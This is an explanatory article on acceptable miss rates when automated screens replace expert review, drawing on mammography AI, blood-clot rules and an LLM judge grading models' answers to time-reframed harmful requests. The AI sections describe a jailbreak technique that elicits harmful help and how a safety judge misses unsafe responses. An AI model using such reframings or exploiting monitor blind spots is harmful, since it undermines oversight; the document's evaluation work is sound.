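# Acceptable miss rates for automated screens that may replace expert audits

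## What screens and expert reviews do, and what counts as a miss

A screen is a cheap test that an organisation runs on every case to decide which ones an expert will examine. It flags some cases and clears the rest, which are not examined further. Flagged cases go to a confirmatory review, such as a CT scan, a biopsy, a radiologist's reading or an expert's audit. This review is slower and more expensive, and people treat its result as better evidence. Doctors have long used this arrangement and have careful ways of measuring it. People who evaluate AI systems now use it too, because those systems produce far more output than anyone can read.

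A screen saves a great deal of expert time when the condition is rare, but it can miss cases. A miss is a cleared case that has the condition. Nobody looks at that case again unless it later causes trouble, so the people who run the screen usually never learn of the miss. An acceptable miss rate is the highest miss rate at which they are prepared to clear cases without review. The term is ambiguous unless they specify what the misses are a share of, and two correct figures for the same screen can differ a hundredfold depending on that choice.

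In Norway's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, scored past examinations with a commercial AI system and worked out what would have happened if the 70% with the lowest scores had gone unread. Of the 5,977 cancers that the radiologists had caught at screening, 107 (1.8%) were in that group. But doctors had diagnosed another 1,812 cancers between screening rounds, and 625 of these "interval cancers" were in the group as well. If both kinds are counted, the same software at the same threshold would have cleared 732 of 7,789 cancers, or 9.4%.

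In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested whether three language models would refuse harmful requests. They wrote 60 requests in English and Hausa, each with four time framings (for example, asking how people cheated in exams five years ago instead of how to cheat now), and collected 1,440 responses. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each response safe or unsafe, acting as an LLM judge (a language model that grades another's output). Two human experts then annotated 270 of the responses. Said and Sani report a false negative rate of 9.6% for the judge, which they interpret as one violation missed in ten. That interpretation is almost certainly wrong and the real miss rate higher, but explaining why requires some definitions.

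### Triage, add-on and replacement

A new test is usually introduced where an old one is already in use. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three roles the new test can take.

A replacement test is used instead of the old test for every patient. Magnetic resonance imaging replaced myelography, an older X-ray method, for spinal cord injuries in most centres because it gives detailed images and is simpler and safer. A triage test comes before the old test, and only patients with a particular triage result go on to the old test. For example, a patient who tests negative on the Ottawa ankle rules, a simple decision aid, probably has no fracture and doesn't get an X-ray. An add-on test comes after the old one, often for a subgroup of patients. Positron emission tomography is expensive, so clinicians may reserve it for cancer patients in whom ultrasound and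 CT have found no distant spread.

A new test's role determines which errors a study has to look for. To justify replacing an existing test, researchers must compare both tests against the same reference standard, ideally in the same patients. A triage test isn't expected to be more accurate. It is meant to reduce the number of expensive tests, and Bossuyt and colleagues say the main concerns are whether it will miss disease and how much testing it will save. A study can therefore limit reference testing by giving everyone both tests and applying the reference standard only to patients whom the triage test clears but the existing test flags. Any of these patients who turn out to be ill would have been missed by triage. For an add-on test meant to find extra disease, the informative patients are those whom the existing test clears but the new test flags.

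The same screen can lower or raise the number of cases found, depending on whether it comes before or after the expert. Suppose a screen flags 95% of true cases and an expert recognises 90% of the true cases they see. If the screen is used for triage, so that the expert sees only what it flags, the two together find 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90), fewer than the expert alone. If the screen is an add-on that checks the cases the expert has passed, the two together find 99.5%, provided that their errors are independent, which is a generous assumption. Triage reduces the expert's workload by sparing them the cleared cases, while an add-on increases it, because the expert still does all the original reading and then takes a second look at whatever the tool flags.

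*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the report of the GEMINI study, gives results for one AI system both as an additional reader and as a replacement for a human reader. As an additional reader in live use, it increased cancer detection, but workload rose by 6% and the recall rate by 11.3%. In a modelled triage arrangement, it replaced the second of two human readers on a subset of cases. This would have reduced workload by 44% and missed one cancer that routine double reading found. A more cautious setting would have reduced workload by 37% without missing any cancers that double reading found.

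In triage, experts make the final decision only on the cases the screen flags. For the cases it clears, which are usually the large majority, the screen replaces the expert. Before the ankle rules, for example, an X-ray settled whether a patient had a fracture. Now the rules settle it for everyone who tests negative. False alarms come to light when an expert reviews the flagged case, but misses stay hidden, so records from a working screen tend to make it look more accurate than it is (statisticians call this verification bias).

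What a screen replaces depends on what the cleared case would otherwise have received. In the GEMINI triage model, a radiologist still read the cases that the AI system helped to clear, so the software replaced only the second reading. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, modelled clinics that cannot give the reference test to everyone who needs it, and found that a triage test then increases both the number of people tested and the number of cases identified. In those clinics, some patients would have had no expert review even without the screen. *Targeted test evaluation* adds a fourth role, the new test that creates a pathway where none existed, as a first population screening programme does. Such a test can miss cases, but it doesn't replace any expert review.

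A test's role can also change over time. Bossuyt and colleagues noted that most centres used positron emission tomography only as an add-on because of its cost, while some had already moved it to the front of the pathway. So it is worth checking which role an automated screen has now, and whether the evidence for it comes from that role. The LLM judge in Said and Sani's study was strictly a replacement, because its label, safe or unsafe, was final for the four fifths of responses that no expert checked.

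### Three miss rates from one table

This example has 10,000 cases, of which 2% have the condition (the prevalence). The screen flags 95% of the cases that have the condition (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those that do not (its specificity). We assume for now that the confirmatory review is always right. The cases fall into four groups, which form a two-by-two table.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
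|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, goes to review | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| Cleared, no review | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The ten misses can be expressed as three different rates. The false negative rate is the share of the 200 true cases that the screen missed, which is 5%, and it always equals one minus the sensitivity. The false omission rate is the share of the 8,830 cleared cases that were misses, which is 0.11%. The third rate is misses as a share of all 10,000 cases, which is 0.1%. It has no settled name but can be called "misses per case screened".

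Each figure is useful to a different person. A patient with a tumour needs the false negative rate, which is the chance that the screen will overlook it. A patient who has just had the all-clear needs the false omission rate to judge how far to trust that result. Someone planning a service for a city needs the misses per case screened to estimate how many tumours will be overlooked in a year.

If the prevalence rises to 20% and the screen stays the same, there are 2,000 true cases. The screen flags 1,900 of them and misses 100. It clears 7,200 of the 8,000 non-cases.

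| | Calculation | At 2% prevalence | At 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | misses ÷ true cases | 5% | 5% |
| False omission rate | misses ÷ cleared cases | 0.11% | 1.4% |
| Misses per case screened | misses ÷ all cases | 0.1% | 1% |
| Referral rate | flagged cases ÷ all cases | 11.7% | 27% |

The false negative rate has not moved, while the false omission rate is twelve times as high. In symbols, with prevalence p, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp:

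false omission rate = (1 − Se) × p ÷ [(1 − Se) × p + Sp × (1 − p)]

The same relation is easier to handle in odds. The odds that a cleared case has the condition equal the odds before the test, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplied by the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − Se) ÷ Sp. Here that ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.90, or one eighteenth. A clearance from this screen therefore divides the odds by eighteen wherever sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and how safe the result is depends on the odds before the test.

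A low false omission rate may therefore be little evidence that a screen works. A screen that cleared every case without looking would have a false omission rate equal to the prevalence, which is 2% in the first version of the example. Breast cancer is rarer than that among women who attend screening, so the rate can be even more misleading there. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, ran an open-source risk model called Mirai on 114,229 mammograms, 864 of them from women who had a cancer diagnosis within a year. At one of the thresholds they examined, Mirai cleared 85,220 examinations, three quarters of the total, and 223 of these were cancers. The false omission rate was 0.26%, or about one cleared examination in 380, but clearing everything unread would have produced a rate of only 0.76%. The 223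 missed cancers were 26% of all the cancers (own arithmetic). Readers given only the 0.26% figure will form a very different opinion of Mirai at this threshold from readers given only the 26% figure, although both are correct.

Bernstein and colleagues also distinguish gross misses from net misses, a distinction that applies whichever denominator is used. Mirai cleared 223 cancers, which is the gross count. Radiologists reading in the ordinary way had also overlooked 82 of these, so the net count, the cancers that radiologists caught and the screen would have lost, is 141. Using the net count lowers the false omission rate to 0.17%. The net loss would shrink further if radiologists, with fewer exams to read and a higher share of cancers among them, found some of the 66 cancers that Mirai retained but they had originally overlooked. Finding 30% of those would reduce it to 121. Bernstein and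 colleagues stress that the 30% is hypothetical, and nobody has measured it.

The Norwegian figures divide the same way. The 107 cancers that radiologists had caught are the net loss, and the 625 interval cancers are ones that ordinary screening had also missed. Counting only the net loss, Hovda and colleagues estimate that leaving 70% of examinations unread would have lowered the programme's sensitivity from 76.7% to 75.3%. Net misses suit a decision about whether to introduce a screen, because they measure the change from present practice. But they are the wrong measure of how far a woman can trust an all-clear, because they leave out tumours that radiologists would also have missed. Computing a net figure also requires records of experts reading the cases that the screen clears, and those records stop accumulating once the screen replaces the experts.

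Accuracy studies less often report misses per case screened, but the measure suits trials. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of 105,934 women, in which researchers counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 participants with AI-supported mammography and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard double reading. Randomisation made the two groups comparable, so the researchers could divide by everyone screened without establishing how many cancers had been visible on the day. Interval cancers include some tumours that grew after the examination, so the rate measures what screening failed to prevent and only roughly what was overlooked.

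### One rule for excluding blood clots, in two kinds of patient

The effect of prevalence also appears in real data. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the lung that is potentially fatal and hard to recognise, and doctors have devised several rules to decide which patients can safely go without a scan. In *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, Geersing, Takada and colleagues (2022) pooled individual records of 35,248 patients from 23 studies to see how the rules perform in different settings. Their main measure of safety is the false omission rate, which they call the "failure rate" and which is the share of patients cleared by a rule who have a clot.

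One of the rules is PERC, the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria, a list of eight clinical items. Geersing and colleagues tested it together with a score of 4 or less on the Wells rule, a points system for judging how likely a clot is. They had data for two groups: people who came to an emergency department on their own initiative, and people whom another doctor, usually a general practitioner, had referred to hospital because a clot seemed likely.

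| PERC with a Wells score of 4 or less | Self-referred emergency patients | Referred patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prevalence of clots in the setting | 7% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| Specificity | 22.2% | 12.0% |
| Share of patients cleared | 21% | 10% |
| Failure rate | 1.12% | 6.01% |

PERC missed a smaller share of the clots in referred patients than in self-referred patients, but its all-clear was wrong five times as often in the referred group. Both results follow from the mix of patients in each group. Among 10,000 self-referred patients, 700 would have a clot and PERC would miss 30 of them (own arithmetic, from the pooled figures). It would also clear about 2,070 patients without a clot, so 30 of roughly 2,100 all-clears would be wrong. Among 10,000 referred patients, 2,000 would have a clot and PERC would miss 49 of them, but it would clear only 960 patients without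 one, so 49 of about 1,010 all-clears would be wrong.

This reconstruction gives failure rates of about 1.4% and 4.8%, compared with the published 1.12% and 6.01%. An exact match was unlikely because Geersing and colleagues estimated each measure in a separate statistical model. Their results for referred patients also rest on only 6,736 of the 17,052 people in that setting, and the prevalence among those 6,736 may not have been 20%. The reconstruction still reproduces the direction and rough size of the gap between the two rates.

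The odds form separates the effect of the rule from the effect of the odds before anyone applied it. The negative likelihood ratio is 0.19 for self-referred patients and 0.20 for referred patients, so a clearance from PERC was about equally strong evidence in both groups. Sensitivity was better among the referred, but worse specificity cancelled the benefit. Nearly all of the difference in failure rate comes from the odds before anyone applied the rule, which were more than three times as high among the referred.

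The reason specificity fell is less certain, but age probably contributed. One of PERC's eight criteria is an age under 50. Among patients without a clot, the median age was 46 for the self-referred and 56 for the referred, so more than half of the clot-free referred patients would have failed the rule on age alone. Sensitivity and specificity, though often described as fixed properties of a test, also shift with the mix of patients, but less predictably than the false omission rate does.

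A hospital that set its limit as a sensitivity of at least 97% would have approved PERC for referred patients and rejected it in the emergency department. Geersing and colleagues conclude the opposite from the failure rates. Because specialists generally accept a failure rate of around 1 to 2%, they conclude that PERC is safe for self-referred patients and does not appear to be safe elsewhere.

### An LLM judge with a doubtful denominator

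Said and Sani report a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but they appear to have divided both error counts by the whole sample rather than by the number of safe or harmful responses. The judge agreed with the experts on 234 of the 270 responses. Of the 36 disagreements, 26 were harmful responses that the judge had passed as safe, which is 9.6% of 270. The other 10 were errors in the opposite direction, which is 3.7% of 270.

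The 9.6% cannot be a share of the truly unsafe responses, because 26 misses would then imply about 271 unsafe responses in a sample of 270.

Almost all of the table can be reconstructed from the printed figures (own arithmetic throughout). Said and Sani report that the experts upheld 94.4% of the judge's "unsafe" labels (its precision). With 10 false alarms, that means between 167 and 170 of those labels were correct. They also report a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.692, which they describe as agreement between the two experts. However, 167 correct labels would also give a kappa of 0.692 between the judge and the experts, and no other number in the range does. This may be a coincidence. If it is not, the table looks like this:

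| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 167 | 10 | 177 |
| Judge: safe | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| Total | 193 | 77 | 270 |

The false negative rate is then 26 out of 193, or 13.5%, which is about one violation in seven. The false omission rate is 26 out of 93, or 28%. The 9.6% is misses as a share of all responses screened. The guess about kappa barely affects the first two rates, because any count from 167 to 170 gives a false negative rate between 13.3% and 13.5% and a false omission rate between 28% and 29%.

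Experts rated more than a quarter of the responses that the judge passed as safe as unsafe. The published table does not make this apparent, and the judge's confidence scores, which averaged 0.99, did not reveal it either. Because the judge misses harmful responses more often than it wrongly flags safe ones, Said and Sani correctly treat their main finding, that 64.8% of attacks succeeded, as a lower bound.

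Comparing the judge with mammography shows that the share of bad cases a screen misses is a poor guide to how often its clearances are wrong. At the threshold described above, Mirai missed 26% of cancers, about twice the judge's miss rate for unsafe responses. Yet about one in 380 of Mirai's clearances was wrong, compared with more than one in four of the judge's. Prevalence again explains the difference. Cancer prevalence was 0.76%, while about 71% of the responses the judge screened were unsafe, because Said and Sani chose their prompts to provoke harmful answers. If the same judge screened ordinary traffic in which 1% of responses were unsafe, with the same sensitivity and specificity, its false omission rate would be about 0.16%. The PERC results give reason to doubt that sensitivity and specificity would stay the same. A judge that handles blatant attacks well could do better or worse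 on the rarer and odder failures of everyday use.

The experts in any such table may also be wrong, and a miss can only be defined relative to a verdict that people have agreed to trust. In medicine that verdict is often good but never perfect. Geersing and colleagues cite a study in which 1.2% of patients with a normal CT scan of the lung arteries turned out to have a clot within three months. In *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks consider the case in which a new test may be better than the standard used to judge it, so that its successes look like errors. They suggest looking at the consequences of the decision, or using a "fair umpire", a third test that may be imperfect but favours neither of the other two. Harmful responses from a language model have no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm the verdict, and there is seldom any follow-up.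 Some of the 26 misses may therefore be responses about which reasonable experts would differ.

### Counting responses, behaviours or models

The tables so far depend on a clear definition of one case, which even medicine does not quite have. The Norwegian study recorded one AI score per examination, but not which breast or spot in the image prompted it. If a woman with a tumour in the left breast receives a high score because of a harmless shadow in the right, the examination counts as a success. Hovda and colleagues name this as a limitation and cite an earlier study of the same system, which correctly located 103 of the 113 overlooked cancers it flagged at a strict setting.

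For AI systems, the choice of unit is much wider. An evaluator can count single responses, behaviours (such as a tendency to help with fraud when the question is about the past), or whole models. Said and Sani's data give very different totals depending on the unit. The judge labelled 933 of 1,440 responses (65%) unsafe. Of the 480 prompts, 200 (42%) drew an unsafe response from all three models. All three models gave unsafe responses to more than half of the prompts. Each way of counting has its own prevalence and therefore its own false omission rate, even with the same judge and the same text.

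Error rates for single responses do not carry over to whole models. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model *ever* gives harmful help, and fails it on a single "unsafe" label. If the judge misses each unsafe response with a probability of 13.5%, independently of the others, a model that produces two of them passes with a probability of 1.8%, and one that produces three with a probability of 0.25%. But the judge also wrongly flags about 13% of safe responses (10 out of 77), so a harmless model that answered 480 prompts would collect about 62 false flags, and every model would fail. To get a useful verdict, the evaluator has to require more than one flag, and each increase in that number lets more bad models through.

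The weakest assumption in the calculation is that misses are independent. Said and Sani describe the 26 misses as subtle forms of harm, which suggests that the judge has trouble with certain kinds of content rather than making random errors. If it cannot recognise one kind of harm at all, its miss rate for that kind is 100%, even if its average over all responses is low. Misses can also be concentrated in one model's responses. When Said and Sani had GPT-4o regrade 150 of the responses, both judges rated Claude 4.5 Opus safe in 40% of cases, but the Gemini judge rated Gemini 3 Pro safe in 26% and GPT-4o did so in only 18%. A single false negative rate would not show whether the judge misses more harm in responses from a related model.

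An evaluator can also miss a model's harmful tendency because none of the chosen prompts brings it out. The judge then labels every response correctly and has a false negative rate of zero, but the evaluator still clears a model that has the fault. More careful grading would not help, because the problem is in the choice of prompts. Researchers who test automated auditors, which are AI agents that probe another model over many steps, therefore often plant known faults in models and count how many of those faults, rather than how many harmful responses, the auditor finds.

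## Setting a limit from the cost of a miss and the cost of a review

Specialists accept a failure rate of 1 to 2% for blood clots by convention, and that rate doesn't help set a limit for mammograms or language models. A more general method is to compare the cost of a review with the cost of a miss.

Suppose that reviewing one case costs C and that finding a true case averts a loss L. If a case has probability q of being a true one, a review costs C for certain and averts q × L on average. The review is therefore worth its cost when

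q > C ÷ L

Now take a group of N cleared cases with a false omission rate of f. Clearing them without review saves N × C. It also lets N × f misses through, at a cost of N × f × L. N cancels, so clearing the group pays as long as

f < C ÷ L

This method gives the acceptable miss rate as a false omission rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, if a review hypothetically costs $2,000 and a miss costs $1 million, the limit is 0.2%.

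| | At 2% prevalence | At 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cases cleared | 8,830 | 7,300 |
| False omission rate | 0.11% | 1.4% |
| Saved on reviews | $17.7 million | $14.6 million |
| Cost of misses | $10 million | $100 million |
| Net result of clearing | gain of $7.7 million | loss of $85.4 million |

The same screen makes money at 2% prevalence and loses a great deal at 20%, with a break-even point at about 3.5%. If specificity is held at 90%, the screen can miss up to 8.8% of true cases at 2% prevalence and stay within the limit, but only 0.7% at 20% prevalence (sensitivities of 91.2% and 99.3%). An organisation that requires the same sensitivity everywhere is in effect assigning a different cost to a miss in each population.

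### When to test, when to act and when to do neither

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980, New England Journal of Medicine) gives a fuller version for doctors. A doctor who suspects a disease can leave the patient alone, order a test, or start treatment at once. The paper derives two probabilities of disease that separate these choices. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

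Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give both formulas with the cost of the test included. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, H the net harm of treating someone who does not, and T the cost and harm of the test itself. Then

testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + T] ÷ [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

test-treatment threshold = [Sp × H − T] ÷ [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

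Se and Sp here are the sensitivity and specificity of the confirmatory review. The probability to compare with the thresholds comes from the screen. For a cleared case, it is the false omission rate.

The first formula gives the probability of disease at which a test breaks even for a patient who would otherwise go untreated. If that probability is p, testing brings an average benefit of p × Se × B from the illnesses it finds. False alarms do an average harm of (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H, and the test itself costs T. Setting the benefit equal to the sum of the harm and the cost, then solving for p, gives the testing threshold. If the review never errs, Se and Sp are both 1 and the formula reduces to T ÷ B, which is C ÷ L in different notation.

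Real reviews make mistakes. Suppose that the $2,000 review finds only 90% of true cases and wrongly condemns 5% of the others, and that acting on a wrong verdict costs $20,000. The testing threshold then rises from 0.2% to 0.33%, because reviews miss some true cases and their wrong verdicts add costs. The test-treatment threshold is 14%. In the example with 2% prevalence, 190 of the 1,170 flagged cases, or 16%, are true, so acting on every flag would be slightly cheaper than paying an expert to check them.

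### The 2% threshold for chest pain

Emergency doctors see many patients with chest pain, few of whom have an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, as in a heart attack). In 2018 the American College of Emergency Physicians put the test threshold for these patients at about 2%. It defined the threshold as the probability at which the harms of testing and workup exceed the risks of untreated disease. The policy's summary, *Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndromes*, therefore advises against routine stress tests or CT angiography before discharge for low-risk patients once doctors have ruled out a heart attack.

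The figure probably goes back to Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), who used Pauker and Kassirer's method in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* and arrived at 2.0%. They also pointed out that this was consistent with earlier studies, in which 0.5% to 3.1% of patients had an acute coronary syndrome within 30 days of a negative evaluation. Unlike the calculation, this comparison only establishes what risk doctors already accept, which could be too high or too low.

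If the workup were perfect, a threshold of 2% would mean that the workup's cost and harm equal a fiftieth of the loss from a missed case. But Kline and colleagues report that 25 to 30% of low-risk patients get a false positive or indeterminate result on a stress test, which usually leads to a hospital admission. These false alarms alone could justify the threshold. With a false positive rate of 25% and a sensitivity of about 90%, the formula gives 2% even for a free test if a false alarm does about 7% as much harm as finding a case does good (own arithmetic).

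### Whether the loss can be priced

The ratio C ÷ L requires a single figure for the loss from a miss, but that loss varies from one miss to another. Kline and colleagues counted a heart attack, an angioplasty, a bypass operation or a death within 30 days as an acute coronary syndrome. Their software rated 1,670 patients as having a risk below 2%, and 28 of them had the syndrome. Three died, one had a heart attack, and the other 24 were counted because they had a procedure. The average loss across the 28 patients would be close to the actual loss for very few of them.

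Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) similarly object in *The threshold model revisited* that when doctors define a disease by the events that treatment should prevent, the classic model counts those events twice, once in the probability and once in the loss. They also object that the original model had no explicit place for the patient's values. In their version, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as the harms of the disease has a treatment threshold twice as high.

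Economists often price health at a fixed sum per year of healthy life, such as $50,000. Pines and Szyld (2007), in *Risk tolerance for the exclusion of potentially life-threatening diseases in the ED*, mention the criticism that people differ in what they would pay for such a year. They also note that the patient bears most of the risk in diagnostic testing. An organisation that pays for the reviews while others are harmed by the misses has a reason to underestimate L and set its limit too high.

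These objections matter less if we calculate how much a miss would have to cost for clearing the cases to break even. In the example with 2% prevalence, clearing saves $17.7 million and results in ten misses, so it is worthwhile unless a miss costs more than about $1.77 million. People who put that cost at $300,000 and people who put it at $1.5 million can agree to clear the cases. The exact cost matters only when the plausible values lie on both sides of the break-even point.

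### Whether reviews are harmless

Confirmatory tests can injure people. A 1996 guideline on headache recommended a CT scan followed by a lumbar puncture (a needle into the lower spine) for every patient with a suspected bleed around the brain, however unlikely the bleed. Pines and Szyld estimated that if 10% of such patients have a bleed, a negative scan leaves a risk of 0.2%, or one in 500. Their figure is misses per patient scanned, so the false omission rate would be slightly higher. The puncture gives 11% to 41% of patients a headache. Doctors following the guideline would perform about 500 punctures to find one bleed, and cause 55 to 205 headaches (own arithmetic).

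Finding one bleed may well justify investigating 200 headaches, because a missed bleed can kill. But the guideline allowed no misses, which means a limit of zero, and C ÷ L is zero only if a review costs nothing or a miss is infinitely bad. Pines and Szyld found that guidelines for blood clots and heart disease accepted small risks in comparable patients, and they recommended a standard acceptable miss rate.

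C should include the harm a review does as well as the money spent on it, which raises the limit. *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event* (Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues, 2022) lists infections, falls, false positive tests and unnecessary procedures among the harms of admitting low-risk patients with chest pain. It cites a report in which 4% of hospital inpatients caught at least one infection during their stay. If that rate held for patients with a 1% risk, admitting them would cause four infections for every heart case found. The infection rate would probably be lower for these patients, because they tend to be healthier and leave sooner. In surveys, many clinicians nevertheless want a limit far below 2%.

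### Misses that come together

The formula multiplies the expected number of misses by the loss from each miss. This gives the right expected cost even when misses are correlated, but it can hide a very uneven spread of outcomes.

In the example with 200 true cases, two screens could each miss ten on average, at an expected cost of $10 million, and the formula would treat them alike. The first misses each case independently with a probability of 5%, so it nearly always misses between 4 and 17. The second has a 95% chance of missing none and a 5% chance of missing all 200, perhaps because the condition has taken a form that its designers never saw. The second screen can therefore cost $200 million at once, which could ruin an organisation that can comfortably absorb $10 million a year.

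The expected-cost calculation underestimates the total loss if losses grow faster than the number of misses, because it uses the same L for every miss. For example, ten faulty brakes in ten cities cause ten separate accidents, but ten faults in one power grid may together cause a blackout.

### Average risk and the riskiest cleared case

A group can satisfy f < C ÷ L on average even when part of it should go to review. Suppose the limit is 2% and 10,000 cleared cases include 100 misses, an average of 1%. If 60 of the misses are in a subgroup of 500, the risk there is 12%, six times the limit, and in the other 9,500 cases it is 0.4%. Clearing all 10,000 cases is better than reviewing them all, but reviewing only the 500 is better still, because it finds 60% of the misses with 5% of the work.

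Kline and colleagues report a real example. Their software matches each new patient to earlier patients on eight attributes, such as age, sex and the pattern of the heart trace, and estimates the new patient's risk as the share of those matches who had an acute coronary syndrome. Among the 1,670 patients it rated below 2%, the observed rate was 1.7%, just within the threshold. But the eight attributes do not include troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Of the 1,605 patients whose first troponin test was normal, 16 (1.0%) had the syndrome. That leaves 12 cases among the other 65 patients, or 18% (own calculation). The average looked acceptable because these 65 high-risk patients were grouped with many more at low risk.

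Kline and colleagues suggest combining the software with a negative blood test rather than relying on the software alone. Two of them worked part-time for the company that sells the software.

When a screen produces a score, the same point determines the cut-off. The National Research Council's *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* (2005) shows that, for a case exactly at the best cut-off, the probability of disease times the burden of a miss equals the probability of no disease times the burden of a false alarm. On a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, the slope of the curve at this cut-off equals (1 − p) ÷ p times the burden of a false alarm divided by the burden of a miss.

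Its example is a slow-growing cancer for which early detection adds half a year of life and a false alarm takes away 0.05 years. A patient exactly at the cut-off should then have odds of 1 to 10 of having the cancer, a probability of 9.1%, whatever the prevalence.

| | At 10% prevalence | At 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Best sensitivity | 80% | 42% |
| False positive rate at that point | 17% | 1% |
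| Risk of a patient on the cut-off | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Average risk of cleared patients (own arithmetic) | 2.6% | 0.6% |

At the best cut-off, the average risk of cleared patients is far below the risk at the margin. Someone who mistakenly applied the 9.1% limit to the average could clear a whole population with 1% prevalence without screening anyone, and would miss the 42% of cancers that the best cut-off catches. A screen that misses 58% of cancers can be the right one if the disease is rare and false alarms do enough harm.

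An organisation should therefore apply C ÷ L to the riskiest cases it clears. It can do this by checking the cases just below the cut-off and any subgroup it can identify, although estimates for small subgroups are uncertain. The patients that Kline and colleagues' software rated as very low risk also included 78 with ST elevation, a heart-trace pattern that often signals a heart attack. Four of the 78 (5.1%) had the syndrome, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

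### When one miss is catastrophic or copied

Missing a fault in an AI model can harm far more people than missing one woman's tumour, because the developer may release the fault to everyone who uses the model. Suppose an expert audit costs $200,000 (C), and a hidden fault would reach five million users and cost each of them $100 on average. The loss from a miss (L) is then $500 million, and the limit, C ÷ L, is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If the fault could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion, the limit would be one in five million.

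Nobody could confirm such limits by reviewing a sample of cleared models. As a rule of thumb, showing that a miss rate is below some limit takes about 3 ÷ limit reviews, none of which may find a miss. A limit of one in 2,500 would take 7,500 audits, far more than the number of models any developer releases. Since the limit is C ÷ L, the sample is about 3L ÷ C reviews. At C each, they cost about 3L, or three times the cost of one miss, however cheap a review is. This comes to $3 million in the example with $1 million misses, which is affordable when clearing saves $17.7 million in reviews, but to $1.5 billion for the AI developer.

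The estimate of L also becomes very imprecise at this scale. Two reasonable people may differ by a factor of a thousand on the cost of a disaster, and their limits will differ by the same factor.

An organisation can also cap the total number of expected misses. The limit C ÷ L (the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss) doesn't depend on volume, so a screen that passes with ten misses in 10,000 cases also passes with a thousand misses in a million. Under a cap of five expected misses a year, the organisation would have to improve the screen or clear fewer cases as it grew. The cap is a sensible addition for ordinary losses but helps less with catastrophes. A developer that releases 50 models in a decade and wants at most a one in 1,000 chance of a disastrous miss over that period needs a miss rate of one in 50,000 per release, which is even harder to verify than one in 2,500.

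A second check is more promising because it can reduce a modest miss rate to a very small one. Böttcher and Felder analyse a rule under which patients who test negative take a second test, and a positive result on either leads to treatment. If the errors are independent, the combined miss rate is (1 − Se₁) × (1 − Se₂). Two screens that each miss 5% of true cases would together miss 0.25%, and testers can measure each screen's 5% rate with a few hundred known cases. In the example with 2% prevalence, a second screen as accurate as the first would reduce the expected misses from 10 to 0.5, while adding about 890 reviews. After subtracting the cost of those reviews, the second screen would be worth up to about $870 per cleared case (own arithmetic).

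This result depends on the errors being independent. Böttcher and Felder assume they are, but warn that test results may be correlated in practice and that manufacturers usually report the accuracy of each test separately. Suppose that 1% of true cases are of a kind that neither screen can detect, and that each screen still misses 5% overall. The combined miss rate is then about 1.2%, nearly five times the figure under independence. Two language models trained on similar text could easily fail on the same 1% of cases. It is safer to use a barrier that works differently, such as releasing a model to a few thousand users first and withdrawing it if trouble appears. Such a release also reduces L, but only for faults that show early and do reversible harm.

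The last option is to keep the expert audits and use the screen only as an addition to them. The organisation then gives up the saving, N × C. For 50 models at $200,000 each, this is $10 million, a fiftieth of the loss from one miss in the example. When decisions are few and a miss could be disastrous, replacement saves too little to justify relying on a limit that nobody can check. This argument is much weaker for millions of single responses, where the saving is large, a miss usually does limited harm, and sampling can verify the limit.

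Keeping the expert does not remove the risk, because experts miss things too. Pauker and Kassirer's upper threshold, the test-treatment threshold, accounts for this. When the probability of danger is above it, acting as if the danger were present is better than relying on any review. In the earlier example, with a review that misses 10% of true cases, raising the loss from $1 million to $100 million lowers this threshold from 14% to 0.17%. Precautionary safeguards for AI models are based on this reasoning.

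## Setting a limit by comparison with experts, by survey and by regulation

Many people who set limits avoid estimating the harm a miss does, because it is hard to estimate. They look instead at how many cases experts already miss, and argue that if the public accepts those misses, it should also accept a screen that misses no more. This argument from parity requires only a reliable count of the experts' misses.

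### Matching the CT scan

Specialists in blood clots make the argument openly. Their reference test, a CT scan, has a failure rate (false omission rate) of 1.2%, as mentioned earlier, so a doctor who scanned every patient would still send some home with a clot. Geersing and colleagues write that one could therefore call any rule with a failure rate of around 1 to 2% as safe as scanning everyone.

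The 1.2% benchmark is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.48% to 2.60%. The failure rate also depends on which patients are scanned, as every false omission rate does. It was 6.3% among those with a high probability of a clot before the scan.

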